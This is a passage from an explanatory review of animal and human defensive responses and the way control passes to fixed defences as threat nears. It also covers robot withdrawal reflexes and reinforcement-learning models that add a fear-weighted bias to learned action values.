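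- Stimulating the front of the lateral column made a rat face a threat and back away from it, and sent more blood to the head.
- Stimulating the back of the same column made it flee, with more blood going to the hind legs.
- Stimulating the ventrolateral column made it still and unresponsive, and its blood pressure and heart rate fell.

Stimulating either column also dulls pain, so a minor injury doesn't interrupt the defence. The response thus combines movement, circulation and pain control.

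Brief pain in the skin mainly activates the lateral column, while muscle pain and long-lasting skin pain activate the ventrolateral one. Henderson and colleagues interpret this as a distinction between pain an animal can escape and pain it can't. A reflex layer can evidently sort dangers to some extent before it responds, even though it has few responses.

### Why some escapes are hard to teach

Bolles used this small repertoire to explain a puzzle from the laboratory. In a typical avoidance experiment, a warning signal comes on, and a rat receives a shock a few seconds later unless it first performs a particular action. Rats usually learn to run to another compartment or jump out of the box within a few trials, but they may need hundreds of trials to learn to press a lever, and some never do. Hungry rats readily learn to press a lever for food, so the lever itself is not the problem.

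In both boxes, the rat learns that the signal predicts the shock, so it becomes afraid and freezes. Freezing doesn't prevent the shock, and after enough failures the rat may try running instead. In the box with a second compartment, running works, and the rat quickly adopts it. In the lever box, running fails too, and the rat goes from one useless defence to another. The shocks keep it afraid, and fear makes it less likely to try non-defensive actions such as pressing the lever.

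If the rat never presses the lever after the signal, it never finds out that pressing would prevent the shock. The fixed response therefore limits what the rat has the chance to learn, as well as competing with what it has already learned.

Some rats do learn to press the lever, so the repertoire makes such learning difficult but not impossible. People may have a similar repertoire, although the evidence is indirect. Harrison and colleagues cite studies in which people read descriptions of threatening situations and chose what they would do. Most choices matched what rats do in comparable situations, but people may act differently in real danger.

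### Pain reflexes for robots

Robot engineers have copied both the detector and the response. Kuehn and Haddadin designed an artificial nervous system for robots in which simulated neurons turn a collision into a series of pulses, and the severity of the resulting "pain" determines which reflex follows. Vorndamme and colleagues built a "reflex engine" that overrides the robot's normal movements after a collision. Depending on the reflex, the robot continues, relaxes or abandons its task.

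Babayeva and colleagues covered an industrial robot arm with ten air-filled pads that measure pressure. Their controller converts the rise in pressure at a pad into a gain, *G*, from 0 for no withdrawal to 1 for full withdrawal:

| Rise in pressure (hPa) | Gain |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | 0 |
| 6 to 12 | rises from 0 to 0.35 |
| 12 to 20 | rises from 0.35 to 1 |
| 20 or more | 1 |

Within each range, the gain follows an S-shaped curve. A press of 9 hPa gives a gain of 0.175, and one of 16 hPa gives 0.675. The value of 0.35 comes from the human experiment, where joints moved about 35% as far at three times the pain threshold as they did at four times. The researchers chose the pressures by trying values on their own robot, and say these pressures apply only to that robot and skin.

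Babayeva and colleagues then compared three reflexes. In the simplest, any touch above 6 hPa moved four joints by the same amounts, regardless of where or how hard the contact was. The second imitated the human reflex and varied with both location and strength. The third moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. Fifteen people tried all three and rated the simplest one safest, most natural and most human-like. They judged the third the most appropriate reaction to touch, and did not rate the imitation of the human reflex highest on any measure. The researchers suggest that people value predictability, an advantage of fixed responses that has little to do with speed or learning. The study measured people's impressions, not which reflex would best prevent an injury.

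The pads on that arm report their pressure about every 40 milliseconds. Other robots complete the whole reflex in less time. *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robotic fingertip with a camera inside. A chip next to the camera calculates how deeply an object is pressing into the surface. If the depth exceeds a programmable threshold, the chip triggers the motor directly.

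The researchers pressed a pin into the sensor and filmed the result at 480 frames a second. The finger began to retract an average of 28.3 milliseconds after contact, including 18.1 milliseconds of delay in the motor itself. With a commercial sensor connected to an ordinary computer, the same motor took 169.9 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues cite figures of 65 to 137 milliseconds for the human withdrawal reflex, which is slower than the robot with the chip but faster than the robot with the computer.

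The chip's faster arithmetic probably explains little of this gap. In a separate test, a desktop processor did the same depth calculation in under a millisecond for 99% of frames, so most of the delay must come from the other sensor, the cable and the rest of the software. An engineer who wants a fast reflex may gain more from shortening the path between sensor and motor than from using a faster processor.

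This speed doesn't help if the threshold is wrong. In principle, an engineer could set the threshold with the calculation above, weighing an interrupted task against an injury or a damaged part. But that would require estimating how often each kind of contact is dangerous, which changes when the robot moves to a new job. *Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics (2024)* similarly objects that artificial pain sensors with fixed characteristics may misjudge hazards when conditions change, whereas biological ones adjust their sensitivity. For example, a robot arm that starts packing soft goods might recoil from every bag until someone raises its threshold.

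## Predatory imminence: how control passes to defence circuits as danger nears

A threshold determines whether an animal responds to a danger, but the best response changes as the danger gets closer. Staying still can hide a rat from a cat across the room, but it is little use once the cat has pounced.

In 1988, the psychologists Fanselow and Lester proposed that animals choose between defences according to threat imminence, which is how close a predator is, in space, time or likelihood, to catching the animal. They called the full range, from no threat to fatal contact, the predatory imminence continuum.

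An earlier scheme by Ratner linked defences to distance. As the review *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* describes it, prey freezes when it detects a distant threat, flees as the threat gets closer, and struggles if it is caught. If these defences fail, the prey becomes completely immobile. Fanselow and Lester replaced measured distance with the animal's own estimate of the danger.

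Their proposal also addressed how a frightened animal picks one of its few built-in defences, a question Bolles had left open. In *Negative valence systems* (2022), Fanselow presents the continuum as the answer and divides it into three modes.

### Three modes of defence

Pre-encounter defence begins when an animal leaves a safe place for one where predators might be. It hasn't detected a predator, so it mostly behaves as usual, but more cautiously. In *Changes in feeding and foraging patterns as an antipredator defensive strategy* (1988), Fanselow, Lester and Helmstetter kept rats in a box with a safe nesting area and a feeding area where the floor could deliver shocks. The shocks came at random, at most 1.25 times an hour on average, and nothing the rats did affected the schedule.

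The rats responded by eating fewer but larger meals. This reduced their time in the feeding area, and they received fewer shocks than they would have with their old habits, without harm to their body weight. Rats that received shocks in a separate chamber did not change their meals, so the change was a response to the risk of feeding in that particular place rather than to general stress.

A formula by the ecologists Lima and Dill, which Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, use in their own account of defence, shows why larger meals help:

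*P*(killed) = 1 − exp(−*αdT*)

Here *α* is the rate at which the animal meets predators, *d* is the probability that a meeting kills it, and *T* is the time it spends at risk. Suppose a rat meets a predator once every ten hours outside its nest, and one meeting in 20 is fatal. Four hours outside carry a 2.0% risk of death. If the rat can eat the same amount in two hours, the risk falls to 1.0%.

Pre-encounter defence lowers the risk mainly by reducing *T* and *α*. Once the animal has met a predator, it can reduce only *d*. The predator has to notice the animal, attack it and prevent its escape in order to kill it, so making any of these steps less likely lowers *d*.

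Post-encounter defence begins when the animal detects a predator that isn't yet attacking. A rat typically freezes, because movement makes it easier to see and often provokes an attack. It had been feeding cautiously, but now it stops feeding altogether. It also prepares for sudden action, and its startle reflex becomes stronger.

Researchers usually study this mode in rats that have learned to freeze at a tone that precedes a shock. Rats can learn this from a single pairing of the tone and the shock.

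Circa-strike defence begins when an attack is about to happen or under way. The animal runs, jumps or fights. Mobbs and colleagues describe work by Robert and Caroline Blanchard in which moving a rat's box closer to a cat was enough to make the rat panic and try to flee or fight.

Fanselow compares the continuum to a car with gears. Imminence corresponds to the speed of the car, the type of defence to the gear, and the vigour of the defence to the speed of the engine. As danger grows, an animal performs its current defence more vigorously, then switches to a different defence when the danger increases further.

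A single warning cue can bring on more than one kind of defence. *A fear conditioned cue orchestrates a suite of behaviors in rats* reports that one cue produced a range of behaviours, although laboratories usually treat the warning tone as a model of the post-encounter mode and the shock as a model of circa-strike, which suggests that the tone should mainly cause freezing. A researcher who measures only freezing will miss the other defences.

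### Closeness in space, time and likelihood

Field biologists call the distance at which an animal starts to flee its flight initiation distance. Fanselow cites observations of Thomson's gazelles showing that this distance varies between predators, so distance isn't all that matters. A gazelle lets a hyena come closer than a lion, which is more dangerous. It flees from a cheetah at a greater distance than from a lion, because the cheetah is faster. It also lets a car come closer if the car is going to pass to one side.

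Fish make similar distinctions. In *Reef fish escape responses selectively match predator attack speeds* (2026), researchers showed looming shapes to wild fish on a coral reef at a range of speeds and compared their responses with the speeds of a local predator. The fish responded selectively to speeds typical of an attack. A predator that swims past at its usual pace can therefore come quite close without making them flee.

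This example uses invented numbers to show why speed matters. Suppose a predator closes at 5 m/s, and the prey needs 0.8 seconds to deliberate and then 1 second to reach cover. If it deliberates first, the prey takes 1.8 seconds to reach cover.

| Distance to predator | Time left | If the prey deliberates first | If the prey runs at once |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.0 s | Reaches cover | Reaches cover |
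| 6 m | 1.2 s | Caught | Reaches cover |
| 4 m | 0.8 s | Caught | Caught |

At 10 m, the prey can deliberate and still escape with 0.2 seconds to spare. At 6 m, it will be 0.6 seconds too late if it deliberates, but it can still escape if it starts running within 0.2 seconds. At 4 m, it can't reach cover even if it reacts that quickly, so it may do better to fight.

Deliberation is safe only if the distance *D* satisfies:

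*D* > *v* (*t*_think + *t*_run)

Here *v* is the predator's speed. In the example, the prey must be more than 9 m away. If the predator is twice as fast, this distance doubles to 18 m, which fits the gazelle's earlier flight from a cheetah. If the original predator is chasing prey that is 3 seconds from cover, the distance is 19 m. The calculation explains why a fast, fixed response would be useful at close range, but we need evidence from brains and behaviour to know whether control passes to one.

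Past experience also affects how imminent a danger seems. In *Anxiety, fear, panic*, mice received ten foot shocks without warning and were later tested in all three modes. Compared with other mice, they moved more slowly in an open space, froze more after a single new shock, and panicked more at a noise in the place where they were first shocked. But they reacted less to the new shock itself, so stress did not strengthen every defence.

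This broad definition of imminence may make the theory too flexible. If a researcher uses an animal's flight as evidence that the threat was imminent, the theory's explanation of that flight can't be proved wrong. A fair test has to set the imminence in advance, for example by controlling the predator's speed or the probability of capture.

### From prefrontal cortex to periaqueductal gray

Researchers usually assign each mode to a different set of brain regions. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the hippocampus, which supports memory for places and events, deal with distant or uncertain threats. The amygdala organises the response to a threat the animal has detected. The periaqueductal gray in the midbrain, together with the superior colliculus, produces the violent movements of circa-strike defence.

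The best evidence concerns the amygdala. The basolateral amygdala learns which events predict harm and signals the amygdala's central nucleus, which drives freezing through the lower part of the periaqueductal gray. Fanselow reviews experiments in which researchers damaged or inactivated the central nucleus in rats. Fear no longer strengthened the rats' startle reflex, but they still startled normally at a loud noise. Stimulating the central nucleus strengthened the startle. The central nucleus therefore adjusts the reflex but isn't needed to produce it.

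Damage to a neighbouring region, the bed nuclei of the stria terminalis, has a more specific effect. Hammack and colleagues trained some rats to expect a shock after a one-minute tone and others to expect it after a ten-minute tone, then tested both groups for ten minutes. The damage reduced freezing only in the rats trained with the long tone, starting in the first minute of the test. Fanselow concludes that this region helps the animal learn about dangers whose timing is hard to predict. An event that could happen at any point in ten minutes is less imminent than one due within a minute, even if it is equally certain.

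Evidence for the periaqueductal gray's role also comes largely from interventions in animals, such as stimulating its columns and inactivating its input from the colliculus. In *Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor*, Wang, Schuette and colleagues (2021) traced another input, from the hypothalamus, that controls how vigorously mice escape both innate and learned threats.

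The evidence for the prefrontal cortex is weaker. Ma, O'Malley and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent direct and indirect cortical streams shape avoidance decisions in mice*, trained mice to avoid a shock by moving to the other side of a box when they heard a warning signal. The mice avoided fewer shocks when the researchers silenced a pathway from the medial prefrontal cortex to the thalamus during the signal, but not when they silenced it between trials.

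This is causal evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to learned avoidance, but it doesn't show that the region specialises in distant threats, because the mice had already detected the warning and the shock was only seconds away. Stimulating the same pathway also impaired avoidance, so more prefrontal activity doesn't necessarily mean better control. The idea that prefrontal control fades as a predator approaches rests mainly on brain imaging in people, which can show that activity changes with distance but not that the activity causes the behaviour.

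### A virtual predator in a maze

The best-known of these imaging experiments appeared in *Science* in 2007. Dean Mobbs and colleagues at University College London had 14 people steer a blue triangle through a maze on a screen while a computer-controlled circle chased them. If the circle caught them, they received one electric shock or three, and they knew in advance which. Chases lasted 16 to 32 seconds, so people couldn't tell when one was about to end. In a comparison task, they copied the movements from a recorded chase, without shocks.

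The predator caught people in 62.5% of chases when three shocks were at stake and 67.0% when one was, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers measured brain activity with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, was more active when the predator was far away. The periaqueductal gray, a region in the midbrain, was more active when the predator was close, especially if capture meant three shocks. Its activity was also greater in people who later reported more dread of the predator or less confidence that they could escape.

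The amygdala results resembled those from rats. In chases with three shocks at stake, a distant predator activated an area around the basolateral amygdala, and a near one activated an area around the central nucleus. However, these structures are small, and the sample was only 14 people.

The review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes a follow-up experiment in which people made more steering errors as capture became more likely, and these errors led to their capture. They reported the most panic in these situations, and their panic correlated strongly with activity in the periaqueductal gray.

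The experiment found that panic, errors and midbrain activity occur together, but did not establish which comes first. A fixed defence may have taken over and disrupted the learned skill of steering. Alternatively, the steering mistakes may have had another cause and led to panic by bringing the predator closer.

### The decision to flee

In *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018) studied the decision to run, whereas the maze experiment recorded people who were already running. Twenty-eight people each played 96 trials of a game in which a virtual predator came slowly down a runway towards them. They had to press a button to flee before it attacked.

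The runway was 90 units long, and each player waited 10 units from the exit. The predator approached at 4 units a second and attacked at 10. Players earned more money the longer they waited, but if the predator caught them, they lost that trial's money and could receive a shock.

There were three types of predator, each with its own colour, and all three moved at the same speeds. The type Qi and colleagues call "fast-attacking" attacked from further away than the "slow-attacking" type, which gave the player less time to watch it. At 4 units a second, every 4 units of extra attack distance removed one second of watching time. The exact distance varied from trial to trial, so players had to learn from experience what to expect of each colour.

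Fast attackers caught each player 8 times on average, compared with 4 for slow attackers. Players also rated the fast ones harder to escape. When two shocks were at stake instead of one, players became more cautious about slow attackers, but the number of shocks made no clear difference to when they fled from fast ones. Apparently they could adjust their decision to the size of the penalty only when they had enough time.

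Qi and colleagues examined brain activity in the two seconds before the button press. The periaqueductal gray and the midcingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling movement, were more active before escapes from fast attackers, while the hippocampus, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex were more active before escapes from slow ones. They call the first group of regions the "reactive fear" circuit and the second the "cognitive fear" circuit.

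Their design helps separate time from distance. No one could escape once an attack had begun, so players who got away from a fast attacker usually had to leave while it was further off than a slow attacker would have been. The periaqueductal gray was therefore more active before people fled from a more distant predator. This makes sense if imminence depends on the time left, but would be surprising if the region responded only to nearness in space.

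The same feature makes "reactive" a misleading name, because players could survive an attack only by predicting it. Even the quick escapes drew on what they had learned about each predator. Qi and colleagues also compared each decision with the one an ideal learner with the same preferences would have made. Decisions closer to that ideal came with more activity in the midcingulate cortex for fast attackers and in the hippocampus for slow ones.

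A follow-up by some of the same researchers supports a difference between the two kinds of decision. In *Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety*, Fung, Qi and colleagues found that people's general level of anxiety affects their slow decisions to escape.

### What else changes as a threat gets closer

In the maze, a nearby predator was also more likely to catch the player. As it approached, players had more reason to expect pain and less control over the outcome. Any of these changes could have caused the shift in brain activity that the researchers linked to distance.

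Activity in the prefrontal cortex could also be a response to safety. Yao, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Attentional set to safety recruits the ventral medial prefrontal cortex*, asked 22 people to judge the direction of moving dots while watching for a coloured dot that indicated the risk of a shock. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when they were looking for a sign of safety than for a sign of increased danger. In the maze, it may have been active when the threat was distant because people were relatively safe or were looking for a safe place, rather than because they were planning an escape.

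Having control over a threat has effects of its own. Stegmann and Gamer (2026), in *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention*, showed 60 people a coloured signal and then a picture of a face. After the face had been visible for about seven seconds, a shock either always came, came unless the person pressed a key quickly, or never came. The timing was the same in all three conditions, which differed only in whether a shock was coming and whether the person could avoid it.

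When people could avoid the shock, their heart rate slowed and their gaze stayed closer to the centre of the picture. Alpha activity, a brain rhythm that weakens as visual attention increases, also fell further than when the shock was certain. These changes resemble those of an animal that freezes while preparing to act. The comparison between the two conditions isn't perfect, because the avoidable shock arrived in only 47.8% of trials and only the avoidable condition required preparing a movement. Still, it shows that people can respond differently to two shocks that are equally close in time.

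*Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans* (Vieira and Olsson, 2022) reports almost the reverse of the expected pattern in the brain. The researchers scanned 49 people who were deciding whether to help someone else avoid a shock, at the risk of receiving one themselves. Participants had to decide either several seconds before the shock was due or just before it, but they always had the same amount of time to respond.

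The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex were more active for distant threats than for imminent ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Two frontal areas were more active for imminent threats. People also responded faster to imminent threats, so they had noticed the difference. The discrepancy may have arisen because people were deciding whether to help rather than escaping, but the result suggests that the usual relationship between threat distance and brain activity doesn't hold in every task in which a shock is approaching.

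Varying nearness and control independently separates their effects. Maithani and Asthana (2026), in *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, did this with 39 people in a virtual city on a computer screen. An attacker appeared either near or far away, and the person's character was either in the open or at the closed end of a lane. People had seven seconds to press one key to fight or another to flee.

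Nearness and the chance of escape both affected reaction times. Recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) from 29 of the participants also showed differences at one electrode over the front of the head. But people mostly chose to fight, whatever the situation. Maithani and Asthana suggest this was because losing had no consequences. All eight electrodes were at the front of the head, so the recordings could not show whether control had passed to the midbrain. Researchers could answer that question by combining the design with real shocks and a scanner that covers the midbrain.

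### Escapes with a destination

Evans and colleagues argue that successful escape depends partly on an animal's stored knowledge and internal state. If they are right, a fixed defence does not simply replace the learned policy at close range, because the animal still uses what it has learned as it flees. Ethologists traditionally described escape largely as a fixed action triggered by a particular stimulus.

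Much of the evidence comes from Branco's laboratory. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, showed that a mouse's escape depends on what it has quickly learned about the location of shelter, so it has to explore before it can know where to run.

In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) gave mice a choice of escape routes. Mice can react to a threat in about 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time to compare routes. On their first encounter with a threat, after only about ten minutes in the new surroundings, they still preferred short routes that kept them heading roughly towards the shelter.

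The mice had made no earlier escapes from which to learn this preference, so Claudi and colleagues conclude that the rule for choosing a route is innate. The mouse applies this rule to a map it has learned. It therefore doesn't have to learn by trial and error which escape routes are deadly. It also does much of the work while exploring, so it has less to work out when a predator appears. In the earlier calculation, this would shorten *t*_think and let the mouse wait until the predator was closer.

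Another experiment shows that part of the supposed circuit for distant threats remains important during escape. In *Hippocampal-hypothalamic circuit controls context-dependent innate defensive responses*, researchers let mice explore a maze with 20 holes, one of which led to a shelter. Later, they played an ultrasonic sound that makes mice flee while using light to block signals from the hippocampus to part of the hypothalamus. These mice were worse at escaping to the shelter than mice without the block, although both groups had found it during exploration and spent similar amounts of time there.

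The mice in these experiments all fled from a shadow or a sound while they could still reach cover, and no predator had caught them. The experiments show that flight can use learned knowledge, but the final defence at the moment of contact could still be more rigid.

### Switch, blend or parallel control

Researchers disagree about how control changes as a threat approaches. It may switch completely from the learned policy to a fixed defence. Alternatively, both may influence each action, with the fixed defence gradually counting for more as the danger grows. The policy and the defence could also work in parallel, each controlling a different part of the response.

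The Fanselow Lab favours something close to a switch between types of defence. Its page *Predatory Imminence Continuum* explains that the circuits for freezing and circa-strike defence inhibit each other, which lets the animal change quickly from one to the other. A switch makes sense for incompatible movements, since an animal that half freezes and half runs gets the benefit of neither. But freezing and fleeing are both built-in responses, so a rapid change between them doesn't show that the learned policy gives up control just as suddenly.

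Brain activity in the maze experiment varied with the predator's distance, which seems to support a gradual change, but averaging can make sudden switches look gradual. Suppose the periaqueductal gray takes full control when the predator is 10 squares away in one chase, and at 8, 6, 4 and 2 squares in four others. It then has control in one of the five chases at 9 squares, three at 5 squares and all five at 1 square. The average rises steadily even though the switch is sudden in every chase. Functional MRI can also make a sudden switch look gradual, because blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond to neural activity.

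This delay affects measurements of movement less. In the virtual-reality experiments of *Functional sophistication in human escape*, people under attack averaged about 1.3 to 1.4 m/s when the threat was slow and 1.9 m/s when it was fast. When they had more time, they also moved more slowly and turned their heads more towards the threat. Looking back makes it easier to see whether the danger has passed. People therefore still adjusted their movements while escaping, though averages across people can't show how smoothly each person did so.

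If the handover were complete, some regions should also become more active again as a threat moves away. The brain-imaging study *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* looked for this. Activity in the brainstem, the insula and parts of the cingulate cortex increased as a threat approached, but no region was more active when the threat became more distant. This is hard to reconcile with a simple exchange between prefrontal cortex and midbrain, although the study may have missed a small change.

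Mobbs and colleagues describe the midbrain defence systems as both connected to the forebrain and in competition with it. They also cite a theory by McNaughton and Corr in which two defensive systems run in parallel, one for cautiously approaching a possible threat and one for getting away from it.

Parallel control fits the shelter experiments best. When a mouse flees, the threat triggers a built-in reaction, memory supplies the destination, and the strength of the threat affects the mouse's speed. The switch from freezing to running can be sudden while speed varies gradually, so researchers may reach different conclusions depending on which they measure. In robotics terms, a single override can replace one part of a learned action and leave another intact.

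Researchers could test the three accounts by disrupting the hippocampal pathway at several distances as a predator approaches. If control switches completely, the disruption should stop affecting where the mouse runs once the switch has happened. If control shifts gradually, the effect should shrink as the predator gets closer. If the systems work in parallel, the mouse should still have trouble finding its shelter when the predator is very close.

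## Arbitration by weighting: adding a fixed bias to learned action values

In a simple arbitration rule, the agent scores each available action, adds a bonus to the actions the built-in response favours, and chooses by the total. A small bonus changes only close decisions, while a large one changes most decisions.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) expressed this rule in reinforcement learning terms in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, using the Pavlovian weight ω. Their simulations concern food rather than danger. In the simplest one, a pigeon sees a lit key. It earns 1 unit of food if it doesn't peck the key and nothing if it does. But pigeons have a built-in tendency to peck a light that predicts food, and real pigeons keep pecking under these conditions.

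Let *v* be the average reward the pigeon has come to expect when the key lights up. The model multiplies the learned value of each action by 1 − ω, then adds ω*v* to pecking alone. The probability of not pecking is:

*P*(no peck) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(*Q*_no peck − *Q*_peck) − ω*v*])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and μ sets how reliably the pigeon chooses the higher-scoring action. With μ at 5 and no Pavlovian influence, a fully trained pigeon refrains from pecking more than 99% of the time. That falls to about 95% when ω is 0.2 and to a little under 40% when ω is 0.8.

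Even at 0.8 the pigeon doesn't peck every time, because it gets no food when it pecks, which lowers *v* and weakens the bias towards pecking.

Dayan and colleagues also simulated a maze in which a light associated with food came on some distance from the food. With a small ω the agent went to the food, and with a large one it went to the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, its destination depended on where it started. A smooth change in ω can therefore look like a sudden switch at one place in the maze and have little effect at another.

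They expected ω to be fairly high in animals, since evolution has tested the built-in responses over many generations. They also suggested that an animal might adjust ω as it learns how well those responses work in its surroundings.

The model is harder to apply to threats. A cue for food nearly always prompts approach, but animals have several defences against a threat, so it isn't obvious which action should get the bonus.

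### Adding fear to withdrawal

Mahajan and colleagues simplified the problem by giving the bonus only to withdrawal. Their agent learns two sets of predictions. The instrumental system learns action values *Q(s,a)* from rewards and punishments together. The fear system ignores rewards and learns *V*ₚ*(s)*, the total punishment to expect from state *s* onwards, with later punishments discounted. The agent then scores its actions, and Mahajan and colleagues call these scores propensities:

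- withdrawal: (1 − ω)*Q*(*s*, withdraw) + ω*V*ₚ(*s*)
- any other action: (1 − ω)*Q*(*s*, *a*)

*V*ₚ is a positive number, so withdrawal's score rises with the pain the agent expects. If the agent added *V*ₚ to every action's score, the differences between the scores would stay the same and fear would have no effect on its choice.

Suppose approaching a berry bush has a learned value of 0.6, withdrawing has a value of 0.2, and the expected punishment is 0.5. The agent chooses at random but is more likely to pick actions with higher scores. A number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. The table uses a temperature of 0.1, which Mahajan and colleagues' agents reach after 360 episodes of training.

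| ω | Score for approach | Score for withdrawal | Chance of withdrawing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 21% |
| 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 49% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 98% |

Withdrawal becomes the stronger tendency once ω exceeds about 0.44. In general, the crossover comes at:

ω = (*Q*_approach − *Q*_withdraw) / (*Q*_approach − *Q*_withdraw + *V*ₚ)

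A strongly fearful agent withdraws more, and the factor 1 − ω also makes it choose less well among its other actions. For example, an agent might have two ways of approaching, worth 0.6 and 0.2. When ω is 0, it chooses the better one over the worse 98% of the time. When ω is 0.9, the difference between their scores shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, and it does so only 60% of the time.

The formula also shows that a large enough reward can outweigh fear. If approach is worth 6 instead of 0.6, the crossover rises to 0.92. In comments that eLife published with Mahajan and colleagues' paper, a reviewer objected that an agent with a fixed ω will accept death if the promised reward is large enough, so the method limits accumulated pain but does not prevent sudden destruction. The reviewer suggested ruling out any option whose harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

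Engineers can also set a limit on average fear and let the weight on the fear term adjust to meet it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy this way. The designers also choose settings so that any trajectory ending in a safety violation gets a lower value than one that stays safe. This answers the objection about large rewards, provided the system correctly predicts which trajectories are unsafe.

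### Letting surprise set the weight

A fixed ω is a compromise between an agent's first hours in a place, when caution is useful, and its later life there, when it knows its way around. Mahajan and colleagues therefore also tried a flexible ω that depends on how badly the agent has been predicting events. They keep a running average, Ω, of the size of its prediction errors, ignoring whether each error was good news or bad:

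Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α)Ω + α_Ω α|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Here δ is the latest prediction error of the instrumental system, α is its learning rate, α_Ω adjusts how quickly the average changes, and κ converts the average into a weight. In the main simulation, α is 0.1, α_Ω is 0.6 and κ is 6.5, so each new error moves Ω 6% of the way towards the size of that error.

At the berry bush, the crossover at ω = 0.44 corresponds to an Ω of about 0.068. If the average error is larger than that, the agent tends to withdraw. Once Ω reaches about 0.154, ω is 1 and the learned values have no weight.

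Since the rule ignores the sign of an error, a pleasant surprise also strengthens the influence of fear. When an untrained agent first reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1, the error is 1. If Ω was 0, this raises ω to 0.39, while a first step onto a painful square, with a penalty of 0.1, raises it to only about 0.04. This is somewhat reasonable, because an unexpected reward is also evidence that the agent doesn't yet know its surroundings.

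In the simulations, Ω starts at 0 because Mahajan and colleagues saw no principled way to choose another value. The fear weight therefore starts at 0, when the agent knows least, and rises only after the agent has been surprised.

### Pain and delay in the grid worlds

Mahajan and colleagues tested fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 against the flexible rule in a grid with painful squares between the start and the goal. Each move had a 10% chance of taking the agent sideways. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, repeated this ten times, and measured total pain and total steps.

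Raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced pain but made the agent take longer to reach the goal. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures. It avoided pain so strongly that it lost track of the goal, and since an episode ended only at the goal, it kept wandering and sometimes slipped onto painful squares. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with ω at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

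The flexible weight fell as the agent learned, but it settled at 0.42 instead of 0 because the agent can't predict random sideways slips, so its errors never disappear. An agent that follows this rule in an unpredictable environment stays fearful indefinitely, even if most surprises are harmless.

Two more simulations show how a fixed bias affects what the agent learns about rewards. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm held a reward of 1, but the agent had to accept at least 0.5 of pain to reach the larger reward. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and a purely instrumental agent visited both about equally. With more Pavlovian influence, the agent went right less often, so the value of the large reward spread less to the squares leading up to it.

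In the other simulation, the agent could take three routes with different amounts of pain. Raising the fixed ω to about 0.7 made the agent safer. Above that, it tended to keep to the painless squares while searching for the reward, and could take more steps and incur more pain.

These results depend partly on tuning. Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values of κ and α_Ω in each grid world, because the typical size of a prediction error depends on that world's rewards and punishments. They claim only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and speed, but report that the results hold over a range of settings. In the main comparison, the fixed agents had only three preset weights, and a fixed weight of 0.3 or 0.4 might have narrowed the gap.

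An animal moving into new territory can't run such a search, so it would need a κ that already suited the size of the surprises there, or a way to learn one.

### The test with electric shocks

To test whether people use a flexible weight, Mahajan and colleagues analysed the choices of 28 volunteers in the virtual-reality task with jellyfish. Each volunteer completed 240 trials, 60 for each of four colours. For two colours, the correct action avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, the shock came 50% of the time whatever the person did, but halfway through the task these colours also became controllable.

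The volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Random choices would have brought 120 and perfect ones about 66, so people learned the task but still made many mistakes. The model predicts that people will withdraw too often from jellyfish they should touch, and that they will be slower to touch correctly than to withdraw correctly. Both biases should weaken once people gain control.

The direct measures of these biases showed no statistically significant effects, which Mahajan and colleagues attribute to noise in the measures. A volunteer who wrongly withdrew could have been showing a Pavlovian response or trying out an action while still learning the task, and most volunteers also had a general preference for reaching out.

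The support comes instead from comparing four mathematical models of the choices. The first learned only from consequences. The second added a constant preference for one of the actions, the third also added a fixed Pavlovian weight, and the fourth made that weight flexible. Mahajan and colleagues scored each model by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting, and the fourth predicted them best. Adding the constant preference improved the predictions most, followed by changing the weight from fixed to flexible.

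The same ranking held when the models also had to predict reaction times. In that version, evidence for one action builds up to a threshold at a speed set by the difference between the two scores. Fear therefore speeds withdrawal and slows touching. The flexible model matched the withdrawal times well but the touching times less well.

This is evidence that the flexible rule describes the choices better than the three alternatives. But uncertainty only fell during the session, so anything else that faded with time, such as nervousness about the equipment, could also make a declining weight fit better. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include colours that became less predictable. They also recorded brain waves, muscle activity and skin conductance, but movement spoiled the recordings. In this experiment they fitted κ separately to each person, so the result doesn't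 show that one setting works for everyone.

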